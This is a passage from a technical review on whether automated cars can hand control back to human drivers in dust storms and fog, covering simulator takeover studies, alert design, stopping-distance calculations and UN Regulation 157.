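Studies disagree about whether older drivers take longer to regain control. Li and colleagues found that drivers aged 60 to 81 took 0.7 seconds longer on average than drivers aged 20 to 35, but the phone experiment found no significant difference. Li and colleagues suggest that reading aloud took older drivers' attention off the road more completely than a hands-free conversation did. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the age gap almost disappeared in fog because the younger drivers' takeover time rose from 3.09 to 4.24 seconds, while the older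 drivers' stayed at about 4.4.

### Fast takeovers can still end in a crash

A driver can brake quickly without understanding the danger. In *Coming back into the loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) used a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds to record separately when each of 75 drivers switched off the automation and when the driver began a clear attempt to avoid a collision.

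During automated driving, some drivers could see the road normally. For others, a grey filter partly or completely covered the screen for 100 seconds, and some also had a task. The filter then vanished, and a yellow symbol flashed to show that the system was uncertain. Three seconds later, the car ahead braked hard, and a driver who did nothing would hit it after another three seconds.

Among drivers without a task, those with a full view switched off the automation after 3.70 seconds on average, compared with 4.53 seconds for those behind the opaque filter. But all groups began to avoid the car ahead after roughly 5 seconds, with no significant difference between them.

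Of the 124 runs that Louw and colleagues analysed, 16 ended in a collision. A late attempt to avoid a collision predicted one, but a slow takeover did not. The researchers measured lateness by dividing the closing speed by the gap between the cars. In every collision, the driver began to act only when this value was above about 0.3 per second, meaning the cars were less than about 3.3 seconds from impact at their current speeds. All the drivers who crashed had only braked, while some who acted just as late avoided a collision by steering.

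Steering can still prevent a crash when it is too late to brake, but in dust a driver may be unable to see whether the next lane is free. A driver who can barely make out the car ahead will find it harder to judge how fast the gap is closing.

Louw and colleagues call their grey filter "fog", as Louw, Kountouriotis and colleagues did in an earlier Leeds experiment with Level 2 drivers, *Driver Inattention During Vehicle Automation* (2015). But in the 2017 experiment the filter vanished when the alert appeared, so the drivers took over with a clear view. Its results show what happens after someone has looked away from the road, not how people drive in fog or dust.

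### How long driving takes to settle

After their first input, drivers tend to weave and vary their speed. Gruden and colleagues combined data from two simulator studies on city roads and found that steering and speed settled within 8 to 10 seconds. Heart rate and skin conductance, which indicate stress, took longer.

Other cited studies give very different times, partly because they define "settled" differently. In three experiments, drivers were asked to say "stable" once they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In another study, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes.

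Drivers' gaze seems to recover sooner than their steering. In the Leeds experiments, the groups looked at different parts of the road scene just after the filter disappeared, but these differences were gone within 2 seconds. A driver can therefore look in the right place and still steer badly.

The effect also depends on the type of task. In research that Gruden and colleagues cite, mentally demanding tasks delayed the lane change that resolved the situation, while visual tasks made steering less steady afterwards.

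Drivers in the studies the overview covers had 6 seconds on average before reaching the hazard. Even on a clear day, a driver with 6 seconds would reach the hazard before fully regaining steady control. Weaving is more dangerous in dust because lane markings are hard to see and nearby drivers have little time to react.

### Takeovers in fog, rain and snow

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on poor visibility. They tested 76 drivers in a fixed simulator, some on a city road at 48 km/h and the others on a motorway at 97 km/h. After a minute of automated driving, the system detected a stationary car in the lane and gave the driver 20 seconds to take over and move around it. Each driver did this in clear weather, rain, snow and fog.

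The researchers counted 75 collisions and critical encounters in total. Collisions included driving off the road. In a critical encounter, the driver finished changing lanes less than 1.5 seconds before the car would have hit the stationary one. Fifty of the 75 events happened in fog, 23 in snow, and two in clear weather or rain. Older drivers had 44 of them.

Poor visibility had a much smaller effect on takeover time. Averaged over all drivers, the differences between the four kinds of weather were not statistically significant, but drivers in fog took much longer to signal a lane change.

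A simple calculation shows why. At 97 km/h, the stationary car was 536 m away when the request came. The table shows how long after the request the car would come into view if the driver kept that speed and could see exactly as far as the stated visibility. The other results are for the motorway only.

| Weather | Visibility | Stationary car comes into view after | Average time to indicate | Collisions and critical encounters |
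|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 m | 0 s | 8.8 s | 0 |
| Rain | 400 m | 5.1 s | 12.3 s | 0 |
| Snow | 200 m | 12.5 s | 18.6 s | 14 |
| Fog | 100 m | 16.3 s | 21.0 s | 29 |

In fog, the driver would be able to see the obstacle only for the last 3.7 of the 20 seconds. By the braking figures used for the Ohio Tesla crash, an attentive driver at this speed needs about 85 m to react and stop, so 100 m leaves only about 15 m to spare. On average, drivers took longer than the 20-second budget to indicate, presumably because many had slowed down.

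The takeover request didn't include a warning that a car was blocking the lane. A message such as "stopped car ahead, slow down" might have helped drivers use the first 16 seconds better. The simulated automation also drove at the same speed in all weather, and drivers would probably have had a better chance if it had already slowed for the fog. The simulator didn't reproduce slippery roads.

Peng and colleagues found no such effect of fog. Thirty drivers watched videos while their car followed another at 80 km/h, either in clear weather or in fog with a visibility of 140 m. When the takeover request came, the car ahead either kept its speed or braked at 2 or 4 m/s². The time gap between the cars was 2, 3 or 4 seconds, and drivers had no other fixed time limit to take over.

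The car ahead braked in 360 runs, and 12 of these ended in a rear-end collision. In more than half of the 360 runs, the cars came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. Visibility had no significant effect on takeover time, the first response or collision risk.

The two experiments are compatible because Peng and colleagues' drivers could always see the hazard. At 80 km/h, a 4-second gap is 89 m, so the car ahead and its brake lights stayed in view even in fog. The danger seems to rise sharply when visibility is shorter than the distance to the hazard, as it was for Li and colleagues' drivers.

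Fog may also make drivers misjudge distance. In Peng and colleagues' study, when the car ahead braked gently and the gap was 3 or 4 seconds, more drivers first pressed the accelerator in fog than in clear weather. The researchers suspect that the drivers who accelerated misjudged the gap. However, the overall effect of fog on the choice of response fell just short of statistical significance. According to *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog* (2012), drivers in fog tend to follow the car ahead closely. A driver who takes over in a line of traffic may therefore close the gap that the automation had kept.

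Another simulator experiment, *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, used fog with a visibility of 300 m. Drivers could always see other vehicles well before the take-over request, and the automation braked if they were less than 2 seconds from a collision. The study therefore can't show how often people would crash when a hazard appears late.

None of these experiments used dust, and there appear to be no published takeover experiments in dust storms. If visibility falls to 100 m, dust should hide a stopped car about as well as fog does. But visibility in these simulators was poor from the start and stayed the same. At the edge of a dust cloud, it could drop sharply between the driver's first look at the road and first turn of the wheel, and no experiment shows how people cope with that.

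### How much time should a driver get?

Many experiments use a time budget of 7 seconds, and according to Liang and colleagues' 2025 study, Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10. Since takeover times vary so much, any fixed budget will be too short for some people. An adaptive budget instead depends on the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for braking or changing lanes after the driver's first deliberate input, plus spare time so the driver doesn't have to rush.

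To find a suitable buffer, Liang and colleagues tested 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove at 100 km/h on a motorway and requested a takeover 7 seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. Each driver took over nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory task, and nobody crashed.

Drivers who had 5 or 6 seconds left after their first input were the most satisfied and felt the least at risk. They also braked and steered more gently than those with little time left. When asked, most drivers said they wanted more than 7 seconds. From these answers, the study derives a rule that sets the time budget by adding 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Compared with a fixed 7-second budget, this rule reduced the average difference from the drivers' preferred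 budgets by 13%.

Under the rule, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, but a slower driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A smooth formula would avoid this jump.

The experiment is also weaker evidence for a 5-to-6-second buffer than it may seem. Every driver had the same 7-second budget, so those with the longest buffers were the quickest to respond, and they may have been better drivers anyway. The design couldn't show whether an 8- or 10-second buffer would be better. No participant tried an adaptive budget, and all could see the hazard clearly.

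Takeover time is also hard to predict. According to Liang and colleagues' review, sensors on the steering wheel and pedals are a well-tested way to tell whether a driver is physically ready. Cameras that track the driver's gaze are good at predicting a delayed response but are less well tested, and poor lighting or a covered face can interfere with them. A car could combine these measurements with information about traffic and the road. It would also need to add time for dust, but no data show how much.

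A budget can also be too long. The review finds that takeovers improve as the budget grows, level off, and then get somewhat worse. If the request comes long before any visible problem, the driver may think it is a false alarm or return to the other task. The 2025 study cites an experiment with two warnings in which drivers preferred them 7 seconds apart. When the gap was 9 seconds, drivers paid more attention to their other task.

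The evidence for a decline is mostly about comfort and efficiency, while safety generally levels off. The review's curve is a qualitative sketch that was not fitted to data. Some studies favour much longer time budgets. One found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, and Gruden and colleagues cite another in which situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. A request that seems early on a clear road could be about right for dust, because a driver may need to recognise the dust from far away.

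### Sound, light and vibration

A driver who is reading may miss a message on the dashboard, so a takeover request should also include a sound or a vibration. Sounds tend to produce the fastest reactions, according to the research Gruden and colleagues summarise, while vibration and coloured cabin light make takeovers less demanding and help drivers understand the situation. Most researchers recommend combining several signals. Tesla went against this advice when it removed the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert.

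Combining warning types makes drivers take over modestly faster. In an experiment from Liang and colleagues' review, drivers watching a video took over after an average of 2.42 seconds with a visual warning alone, 2.23 seconds with sound alone, and 1.95 seconds with light, sound and vibration together. The standard deviations were around 1 second, so takeover times varied more between drivers than between warnings.

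The content of the warning may matter more in dust. Gruden and colleagues cite a study in which drivers reacted faster and used less mental effort when the request included a recommended steering direction. Peng and colleagues suggest telling the driver how urgent the situation is and what to do. But a car whose cameras and lidar are failing may be unable to detect which lane is free, and a wrong instruction could be worse than none. "Dust ahead, slow down" would be safer advice than a steering direction, although drivers would still need to watch for traffic behind them.

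Umpaipant (2024) varied the intensity of alerts in a simulator while some drivers typed. Alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state improved reaction times and takeover performance, especially when drivers were very distracted. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) also argues for matching takeover requests to the situation and the driver's mental workload.

A staged alert first warns the driver to get ready, then to take over. This suits possible hazards that the car can't yet confirm, such as a distant brown haze. If the haze is harmless, the driver has lost only a few seconds from another task, such as reading. If it is dust, the driver is already looking at the road when the second warning comes. The interval between the warnings has to be short enough that the driver doesn't go back to the other task.

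### Showing how confident the system is

A car can also show the driver continuously how well its automation is working. In a simulator experiment, *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. All of them had other tasks to do. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They also appeared to be more aware of the situation and to understand better that the system could fail. Yet they trusted the automation more, perhaps because it no longer seemed to fail without warning.

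*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) builds on this work and on a 2013 study by Helldin and colleagues that also suggested benefits from showing uncertainty. It compares three designs for Level 3 drivers who are doing another task on a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's forward view. The designs are meant to draw the driver's gaze back to the road periodically. In dust, this could help a driver notice the haze before any takeover request.

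Such a display works only as well as the car can detect its own limits. If it shows high confidence while dust hides a truck, it could be worse than no display, because it gives the driver a reason not to look up. In dust, a display based on measured visibility or sensor range would be more useful than one based on the object detector's confidence scores.

Another limit, shown in the Leeds experiment, is that telling drivers the system is uncertain doesn't tell them what the danger is. The yellow symbol meant that drivers should look at the road and decide for themselves whether to intervene, and 16 of the analysed runs still ended in a collision.

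### False alarms and long quiet drives

Drivers who have experienced many unnecessary requests to take over may respond slowly to the next one or ignore it. Dust is so rare that even a good monitor might be right in only about one alarm in 1,000, as calculated earlier, and few people would keep responding promptly to alarms that are so often false.

DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* describes a takeover experiment in a real car. Participants believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering it with a joystick hidden behind a low partition. After several uneventful laps, some participants received a false alarm and others a justified one with the message "sensor malfunction". A few quiet minutes later, the car began to drift without warning. This design lets researchers compare how false and justified alarms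 affect the response to a later failure.

Drivers can also respond less well after a long period without an alarm. Gruden and colleagues cite research in which longer automated drives led to worse takeovers. Another study they cite found no difference in takeover performance between 5 and 20 minutes of automation, although drivers were slower to look back at the road after 20. The decline may be partly due to fatigue and to complacency, the habit of relying on a system without checking it because it has always worked.

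Most takeover experiments are poorly suited to measuring complacency. Drivers had one minute of automated driving before each request in Li and colleagues' experiment, and 30 to 60 seconds in the Delft experiment. They knew a request would come, and most received several in one session, whereas a car owner might drive for months before encountering dust.

Practice seems to help a good deal. Each driver in the 2017 Leeds experiment faced two emergencies, and all 16 collisions happened in the first. Most drivers who had to take over at the edge of a dust storm would be doing so for the first time, so they would probably do worse than the average from repeated trials.

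### Watching the road or allowed to look away

A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road, so they should see a wall of dust approaching and have time to slow down before the cameras fail. A Level 3 driver who looks up only after the car asks them to take over has to make sense of the dust within seconds.

The Leeds results suggest that having the road in view helps less than one might expect. Drivers who could see it throughout switched off the automation sooner than those behind the opaque filter, but they didn't start avoiding the braking car any earlier. However, that hazard appeared only after everyone had a clear view again. If a wall of dust is approaching slowly, the extra time watching the road should help more.

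This advantage disappears if the Level 2 driver stops paying attention. The Leeds group with a clear view had nothing else to do and knew researchers were observing them. On an ordinary trip, the better the system works, the less reason a driver sees to keep watching. Level 2 research takes this into account. For example, *Age-related differences in takeover performance* studied long drives in which older and younger drivers could choose to do other things.

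Driver-monitoring cameras can help at both levels. At Level 2, the car can use them to warn a driver who looks away for too long. At Level 3, looking away is allowed, so the camera should check whether the driver is awake and able to respond, and estimate how much time a takeover will need. Neither use is a complete safeguard, because a camera can show that the driver is looking at the road but not whether the driver understands what the haze means.

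Gruden and colleagues suggest that the car should keep monitoring how the driver responds after the first input, and give further warnings if necessary. They report from an earlier study that some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to prevent a collision. A system that treats any press of the brake as a successful takeover would switch itself off at that point. Gruden and colleagues also cite two studies in which drivers sometimes had almost no chance of regaining steady control. Those studies recommend that the car stop by itself in such cases without requesting a takeover.

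## Is there time to hand over before the dust, and what if there is not?

A driver can take over before the car reaches the dust only if the car detects it from far enough away. At highway speed, the car travels several hundred metres while its software identifies the dust and the driver then looks up and starts driving.

### A wall of dust in view

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a wall of dust that stands still. The software takes an assumed 3 seconds to recognise the dust and then gives the driver a time budget of 10 seconds. The car travels 90 m during the detection delay and 300 m during the budget, so its sensors have to pick up the dust at least 390 m away:

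distance needed = speed × (detection delay + time budget)

If the dust is moving towards the car, the speed in the formula is the car's speed plus the dust's. The last column of the table is for a haboob approaching at 97 km/h.

| Car's speed | Detection delay | Time budget | Distance needed if the dust stands still | Distance needed if a haboob approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 3 s | 10 s | 390 m | 740 m |
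| 30 m/s | 1 s | 10 s | 330 m | 630 m |
| 30 m/s | 3 s | 7 s | 300 m | 570 m |
| 30 m/s | 10 s | 10 s | 600 m | 1,140 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 3 s | 10 s | 260 m | 610 m |

These distances are too short if the driver doesn't respond. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 driving on motorways, a car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the takeover request before beginning its automatic stop. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's usual upper limit, it needs another 7.5 seconds and about 110 m to stop. It would need about 500 m of notice to stop just short of stationary dust. It can't stop short of a haboob, because the dust keeps moving toward the car.

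Some drivers also need more than 10 seconds. In the fog experiment by Peng and colleagues, drivers took up to 5.6 seconds to press the takeover button. After pressing it, they took up to 21.2 seconds to start steering or using a pedal when nothing urgent was happening, and up to 8.3 seconds when the car ahead braked hard.

A car would have to rely mainly on its cameras to recognise dust 390 m away, because lidar shows the edge of a cloud clearly only at close range and radar passes through it. A tall wall of dust should stand out in a camera image from much farther away, although there appear to be no published tests of how early driving software recognises one. A low cloud with a gradual edge may look like ordinary haze.

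If a haboob is still 10 km away, the car in the example has almost three minutes before they meet. A 10-second takeover request would leave most of that time unused. The car could instead tell the driver about the dust at once, suggest the next exit and make the formal request later.

Slowing down also gives the driver more time. Suppose the car is 300 m from stationary dust when it makes the request, and brakes gently at 2 m/s² from 30 to 20 m/s. It reaches the dust after 13.75 seconds instead of 10, and enters it at 72 km/h instead of 108. The UN regulation allows a car to slow down like this while it waits for the driver. Against an approaching haboob, the same braking adds only about half a second, but the lower speed still helps.

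### A dust channel without warning

If a dust channel blows across the road directly in front of the car, the car is inside the dust for the whole detection delay. The car in the example would travel 90 m through the channel before it asked the driver to take over. A driver with an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds would begin to steer or brake after about 170 m. If the channel were 150 m wide, the car would already have left it or hit an obstacle inside it.

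Only the car can respond in those first seconds. If it starts braking at 5 m/s² half a second after entering the dust, it slows from 30 to 20 m/s within 65 m. If it waits 3 seconds to confirm the dust before braking, it needs 140 m. The car could therefore start slowing on weaker evidence than it requires for a takeover request. A false alarm would then slow the car slightly without interrupting the driver.

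Roadside sensors can detect dust that a car cannot yet see. By its fifth monsoon season, Arizona's warning system on Interstate 10 had activated in an estimated 50 dust events since 2020, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation. Montana decided to install sensors after a nine-vehicle pile-up in alkali dust on Interstate 15 in 2013. They trigger flashing signs half a mile on either side of the hazard, according to the Montana Office of Public Instruction. A car travelling at 30 m/s that received such a warning by radio at that distance would have about 27 seconds before reaching the hazard.

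Most roads have no such sensors, so a car may have to rely on wind forecasts and dust warnings. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, suggest that a car should not drive itself where an automatic stop would leave it at unacceptable risk, even if it can otherwise handle the road. For dust, this could mean switching off the automation on windy days wherever dry fields border a road with no room to pull over. Drivers would lose many hours of automation for every dust channel avoided, but the rule wouldn't depend on detecting the dust in time.

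### How fast can a car go and still stop?

Inside the dust, a car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. If it travels at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes at a, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance it covers before braking, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for v gives the highest speed at which it can stop within a sight distance d:

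v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With 50 m of sight and braking at 5 m/s², a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop within the visible distance from up to about 16 m/s, and a system that reacts in 0.5 seconds can do so from up to 20 m/s. The table gives the speeds for three sight distances.

| Sight distance | Reaction in 1.5 s | Reaction in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 31 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 50 m | 58 km/h | 72 km/h |
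| 100 m | 90 km/h | 105 km/h |

A car's quick reaction can't make up for a detection range much shorter than a person's. When visibility is 100 m, the lidar in the earlier example doesn't detect a black car until it is 26 m away. Even with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a car that relied on this lidar could safely drive no faster than 50 km/h. A person who could make out the black car at 100 m could safely drive at 90 km/h, although in practice they would probably notice it later.

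In practice, drivers often go too fast. Reinolsmann, Alhajyaseen and colleagues (2021), in *Sandstorm animations on rural expressways*, studied 63 people in a simulator in Qatar, on a road with a 100 km/h limit. Visibility fell to 40 m over a distance of 200 m and stayed there for another 500 m. Without a warning, drivers averaged about 72 km/h in the thickest part. At that speed, they would have needed 70 m to stop by the formula above. The safe speed with 40 m of visibility is about 50 km/h.

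Warning signs 300 or 500 m before the thick dust lowered drivers' speed by about 8 to 13 km/h at the point where they entered it. Drivers also braked less abruptly there when the signs were 300 m away. But even with the most effective sign, they averaged 65 km/h in the dust. They were already driving manually, in light traffic, so the study does not show how people behave after a takeover. Someone who was reading a few seconds before taking over seems unlikely to choose a safer speed than these drivers did.

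Measurements on Interstate 10 are more encouraging. In one 20-minute dust event, visibility fell below 91 m and the warning system lowered the speed limit in steps to 56 km/h. According to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Dust detection and warning system tracks its first season*, the average vehicle slowed to about 72 km/h, which was above the posted limit but slow enough to stop within 70 m. The average doesn't show how fast the fastest drivers were going, and they pose the most danger to anyone stopped ahead.

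### Why sharp braking is dangerous

Suppose a truck is following the automated car at 30 m/s, 30 m (one second) behind. The car brakes at 5 m/s² until it is down to 16 m/s. The truck driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, but the loaded truck can brake at only 3 m/s². It would need to travel 34 m farther than the car before their speeds matched, which is more than the 30 m gap, so it hits the car. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the truck can brake equally hard and ends up 9 m behind.

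Gentle braking takes more room. The car needs 161 m to slow to 16 m/s at 2 m/s², compared with 64 m at 5 m/s². Detecting the dust early lets it slow gently in clear air, where drivers behind can see its brake lights. If it detects the dust late, it must either brake sharply or drive too fast for what it can see.

Traffic tends to bunch up in poor visibility. White and Jeffery (1980), in *Some aspects of motorway traffic behaviour in fog*, measured vehicles on the M4 in England over a winter. By day, drivers hardly slowed until visibility fell to about 200 m. At about 150 m, most were driving slowly enough to stop within the distance they could see. But they also followed more closely, and in the middle lane the share of vehicles less than 2 seconds behind the one ahead rose from 19% in clear air to 42% in fog. White and Jeffery concluded that the overall risk increased despite the lower speeds.

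Their fog was mostly thinner than severe dust. They cite an earlier study in which most drivers could not have stopped in time at a visibility of about 50 m. Trucks add to the danger because they take longer to stop. Six of the 19 vehicles in a deadly pile-up on Interstate 10 in October 2013 were trucks, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Pull Aside • Stay Alive*. The driver who died in the Montana pile-up was hit from behind by a tractor-trailer.

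### Five possible responses

The Arizona Department of Transportation's advice to human drivers is a useful standard for an automated car. It tells drivers to leave the highway as soon as they see a dust storm approaching. If the dust arrives before they can leave, they should check the traffic, slow down and pull completely off the pavement. They should not stop in a lane or even on the shoulder. Once parked, they should set the parking brake, turn off all lights and keep their seat belts on.

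The National Weather Service also advises drivers who cannot pull off the road to continue at a speed that suits the visibility, with their lights on, sounding the horn occasionally, until they find a safe place to stop off the road.

| Response | Advice to human drivers | What it requires in an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over before the dust | Leave the highway early | Recognising the dust several hundred metres away |
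| Hand over inside the dust | Slow down and look for a way off the road | A driver who can make sense of the scene at once |
| Continue slowly on radar | Only if there is no way to pull off | Staying in the lane without seeing its markings |
| Stop in the lane | Never | Working brakes |
| Leave the road and stop | Recommended | Knowing that the ground beside the road is safe |

**Handing over before the dust** lets the driver follow the advice while the road is still visible. In the first example, a driver who takes over within 3 seconds of the request has another 7 seconds and 210 m before the dust. That is enough to brake to a stop, but it may not be enough to reach an exit, because exits on desert highways are often much farther apart. The driver may have to use the verge, and needs to understand the reason for the request at once.

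**Handing over inside the dust** means the driver takes over for the hardest part of the drive. A stopped car may come into view very late, as in Li and colleagues' fog experiment. Under the UN regulation, emergency braking stays available after the handover, but the car must not switch automatically to ordinary lane-keeping assistance. The driver therefore has to steer when the lane markings are hardest to see.

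The car can make this handover less dangerous by slowing down before the driver responds. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, drivers whose first response was to brake had 78% lower odds of coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision with the braking car ahead. But a car that has already slowed to a safe speed and can stay in its lane has less reason to hand over inside the dust.

**Continuing slowly on radar** is usually safer than stopping in the lane, because following traffic closes on the car more slowly. Suppose the car is moving at 12 m/s (43 km/h), and a driver approaching from behind at 72 km/h can see 50 m ahead, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². The driver closes the gap by 18 m before matching the car's speed. If the car were standing still, the driver would need 70 m to stop and would hit it.

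A driver approaching at 108 km/h would hit the car at a relative speed of about 35 km/h if it were still moving and about 105 km/h if it had stopped.

However, a pile-up can also begin behind a slow vehicle, as it did near Pueblo. Radar may not distinguish a stopped vehicle in the lane from one beside it, so a radar range of 100 m does not mean that the next 100 m of road are known to be clear. If the car can confirm only that the next 20 m are clear, it can go no faster than 43 km/h, even with a fast reaction (see the table above). A precise map might help it stay in its lane, but would not show a pile-up that has just begun.

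**Stopping in the lane** is the easiest response for a car, but official advice rules it out. Kröger and Brettin note that people do not usually consider it safe to stop in a motorway lane. They stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least dangerous state available, which may still be unacceptable. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) likewise argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk".

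Stopping in the lane makes sense if the steering has failed or the car can no longer tell where the road goes. The car could later creep to the roadside, but Kröger and Brettin point out that the original fault could make it swerve into another lane, or that it could surprise drivers who expect it to stay where it is. Under the UN regulation, it must not move off again without manual input, so it may have to stay where it stopped until the dust clears.

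**Leaving the road and stopping** takes the car out of the path of most traffic. It needs less notice than a handover if the car doesn't wait for a driver. In the first example, the car travels 90 m during detection, another 150 m while moving across if that lasts 5 seconds at full speed, and about 110 m while braking. The total is 350 m, compared with 390 m for a handover. The UN regulation's normal 10-second wait would add 300 m.

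Choosing where the car should stop is difficult. Kröger and Brettin treat the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place, whereas Arizona tells drivers to go beyond it. In dust, other drivers may drift onto the shoulder or use it to escape from the lanes. But there may be a ditch, a fence or soft sand beyond it, and a car designed for paved roads may not recognise these. The car could check the verge with its cameras and lidar while the air is clear, or use a map of suitable places, but it would have little way to check the verge once inside thick dust.

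Even a car on the grass is not completely safe. The Illinois driver who pulled off Interstate 55 was hit there by another car. Stopping farther from the pavement probably helps, which is a reason to choose a wide, flat place before the dust arrives.

### Lights on or off?

Drivers in dust may follow the lights of the vehicle in front. According to the National Weather Service, some have followed the lights of a car parked beside the road, driven off the road and, in some cases, hit the parked car. This is why Arizona tells drivers who have pulled over to switch off even their hazard lights, and to take their foot off the brake so that the brake lights go out.

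The UN regulation instead requires the car to switch on its hazard lights when the automatic stop begins, pausing them only while it signals a lane change. The lights must then stay on until somebody turns them off by hand. If a Level 3 car pulled onto the grass in Arizona while its driver slept, its hazard lights would flash at traffic throughout the storm.

Each rule suits a different stopping place, because a car in the lane needs to be seen and a car well off the road must not look like part of the traffic. White and Jeffery's calculations suggest that the choice between them matters most at night. In fog where a driver can see an ordinary rear light from 150 m, an unlit vehicle is visible from only about 50 m. By day, a vehicle's outline is usually visible from farther away than its rear lights, except in the thickest fog. Hazard lights may be brighter than the rear lights in this comparison,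 so they could still help by day.

A car could keep its hazard lights on until it is completely off the pavement and then turn off all its lights. It would also have to hold itself with the parking brake so that the brake lights go out. But a car that wrongly concludes it has left the road would sit unlit in a lane. If the car is unsure, leaving the lights on seems the smaller risk. At Level 3, the car could display a message asking an alert driver to check its position and turn the lights off, which the UN regulation permits.

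The advice to turn lights off is based on past crashes, but the Weather Service doesn't say how many. No experiment appears to have compared how often drivers in dust hit parked cars with their lights on or off.

### Is a human driver a sound fallback in dust?

The case against handing over is that the driver can see no better than the car in dust. A driver who has been reading also needs several seconds to start driving and, unlike the car, doesn't know where nearby vehicles were before the dust hid them.

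Kröger and Brettin call it "paradoxical" to use people to make up for the limits of a system designed to remove human error. They are writing about remote operators who help a car after it has stopped, but their argument also applies to a driver in the seat. A remote operator may be in an even worse position than that driver in dust, because most of the operator's information comes from the car's own sensors.

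The driver can sometimes see better than the car. In thick dust, a person may see a dark car well before a lidar detects it, and a driver can look through a clean windscreen while mud covers a camera. But radar can detect vehicles that no person could see. The argument against handing over is therefore strongest for a car with working radar, because the driver would have less information than the car. In a car with only cameras, the driver and the system are likely to lose sight of the road at about the same time.

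People may also misjudge distance and speed in dust. Earlier research reviewed in *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* links close following in fog to drivers overestimating the distance to the car ahead. Misjudging speed may make drivers more cautious, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones and so makes them feel that they are going faster than they are. In a simulator experiment described in *Foggy perception slows us down*, they drove at 51.3 km/h in fog and 67.9 km/h in clear air. Airborne dust should have a similar effect because it also hides distant objects more than near ones, but a dusty windscreen could make speed seem lower because it reduces contrast equally at all distances. Even drivers who feel that they are going fast may not slow down enough to stop in time.

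One argument for the handover is that drivers can use context, such as ploughed fields, strong gusts and a warning on the radio, to conclude that a brown patch ahead is dangerous. Such knowledge does not always lead to quick action. The Illinois driver knew the local dust clouds but still took about 30 seconds to recognise the danger. In Reinolsmann and colleagues' survey, about 60% of drivers said that after a warning they would slow down only once they saw visibility getting worse. Context is more useful when drivers have minutes to think than when they look up from a phone inside the dust.

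People may also be better than software trained mainly on roads at judging where to pull off. A driver can recognise that a farm track or a flat patch of gravel will hold the car, even if no map lists it as a stopping place. But the driver has to see the ground to judge it, so this advantage shrinks quickly in thick dust.

A third reply is that the car can ask the driver to take over well before it reaches the dust. The driver then has time, in clear air, to understand the situation and perhaps reach an exit, so the objection that the driver can't see either no longer applies. This requires the car to recognise a haboob from far away and the driver to respond, so it fails if a channel of dust appears in front of the car or the driver has fallen asleep.

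Because the car can't predict which of these cases it will face, it needs to be able to slow down and, where possible, leave the road by itself, even if it usually hands over early. A driver's judgement can still help before the dust, but such a car does not have to depend on a driver once it is in the dust.

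## What do vehicle rules and driverless services require in bad visibility?

International rules require a Level 3 car to detect when its sensing range is too short, and to slow down or alert the driver to take over. The rules do not specify a minimum visibility in metres. The carmaker sets that limit and has to convince an approval authority that it is safe. Nobody can take over in a driverless car, so its operator must keep it out of dust or rely on it to stop by itself.

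### How far a Level 3 car must be able to see

United Nations Regulation 157 allows Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. It limits a car's top speed according to its forward detection range, the distance at which its sensors can reliably recognise a target. The table gives the minimum range for four speeds. The last two columns add the braking distance at the regulation's assumed deceleration of 5 m/s² and the reaction time that this leaves.

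| Top speed | Minimum detection range | Braking distance | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

The top speed applies in ideal conditions. When bad weather shortens the detection range, the car must lower its maximum speed so it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle.

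How much it must slow down depends on the vehicle it has to detect. In the earlier example with 100 m visibility, the lidar's range for a white car was just over 50 m, which would allow 70 km/h under the regulation. Its range for a black car was 26 m, which is shorter than any in the regulation's table. The regulation defines detection range for "a target" and doesn't specify the target's colour.

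The car must also check its detection range continuously. For example, the regulation suggests checking that the car has detected an object at or beyond the declared range at least once since it started. This would show that the lidar worked at the beginning of the trip, but not that it can detect objects through dust an hour later.

A separate clause requires the car to detect and compensate for weather conditions that reduce its detection range, for example by refusing to switch on, handing control back, or slowing down "when visibility is too low", a threshold the regulation doesn't define.

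### From the takeover request to an automatic stop

Regulation 157 distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones. Before a planned event, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. At 108 km/h, it must make the request about 410 m ahead, which leaves room for the 10-second wait described earlier and braking at 4 m/s². For an unplanned event, the car doesn't have to make the request until it detects the event.

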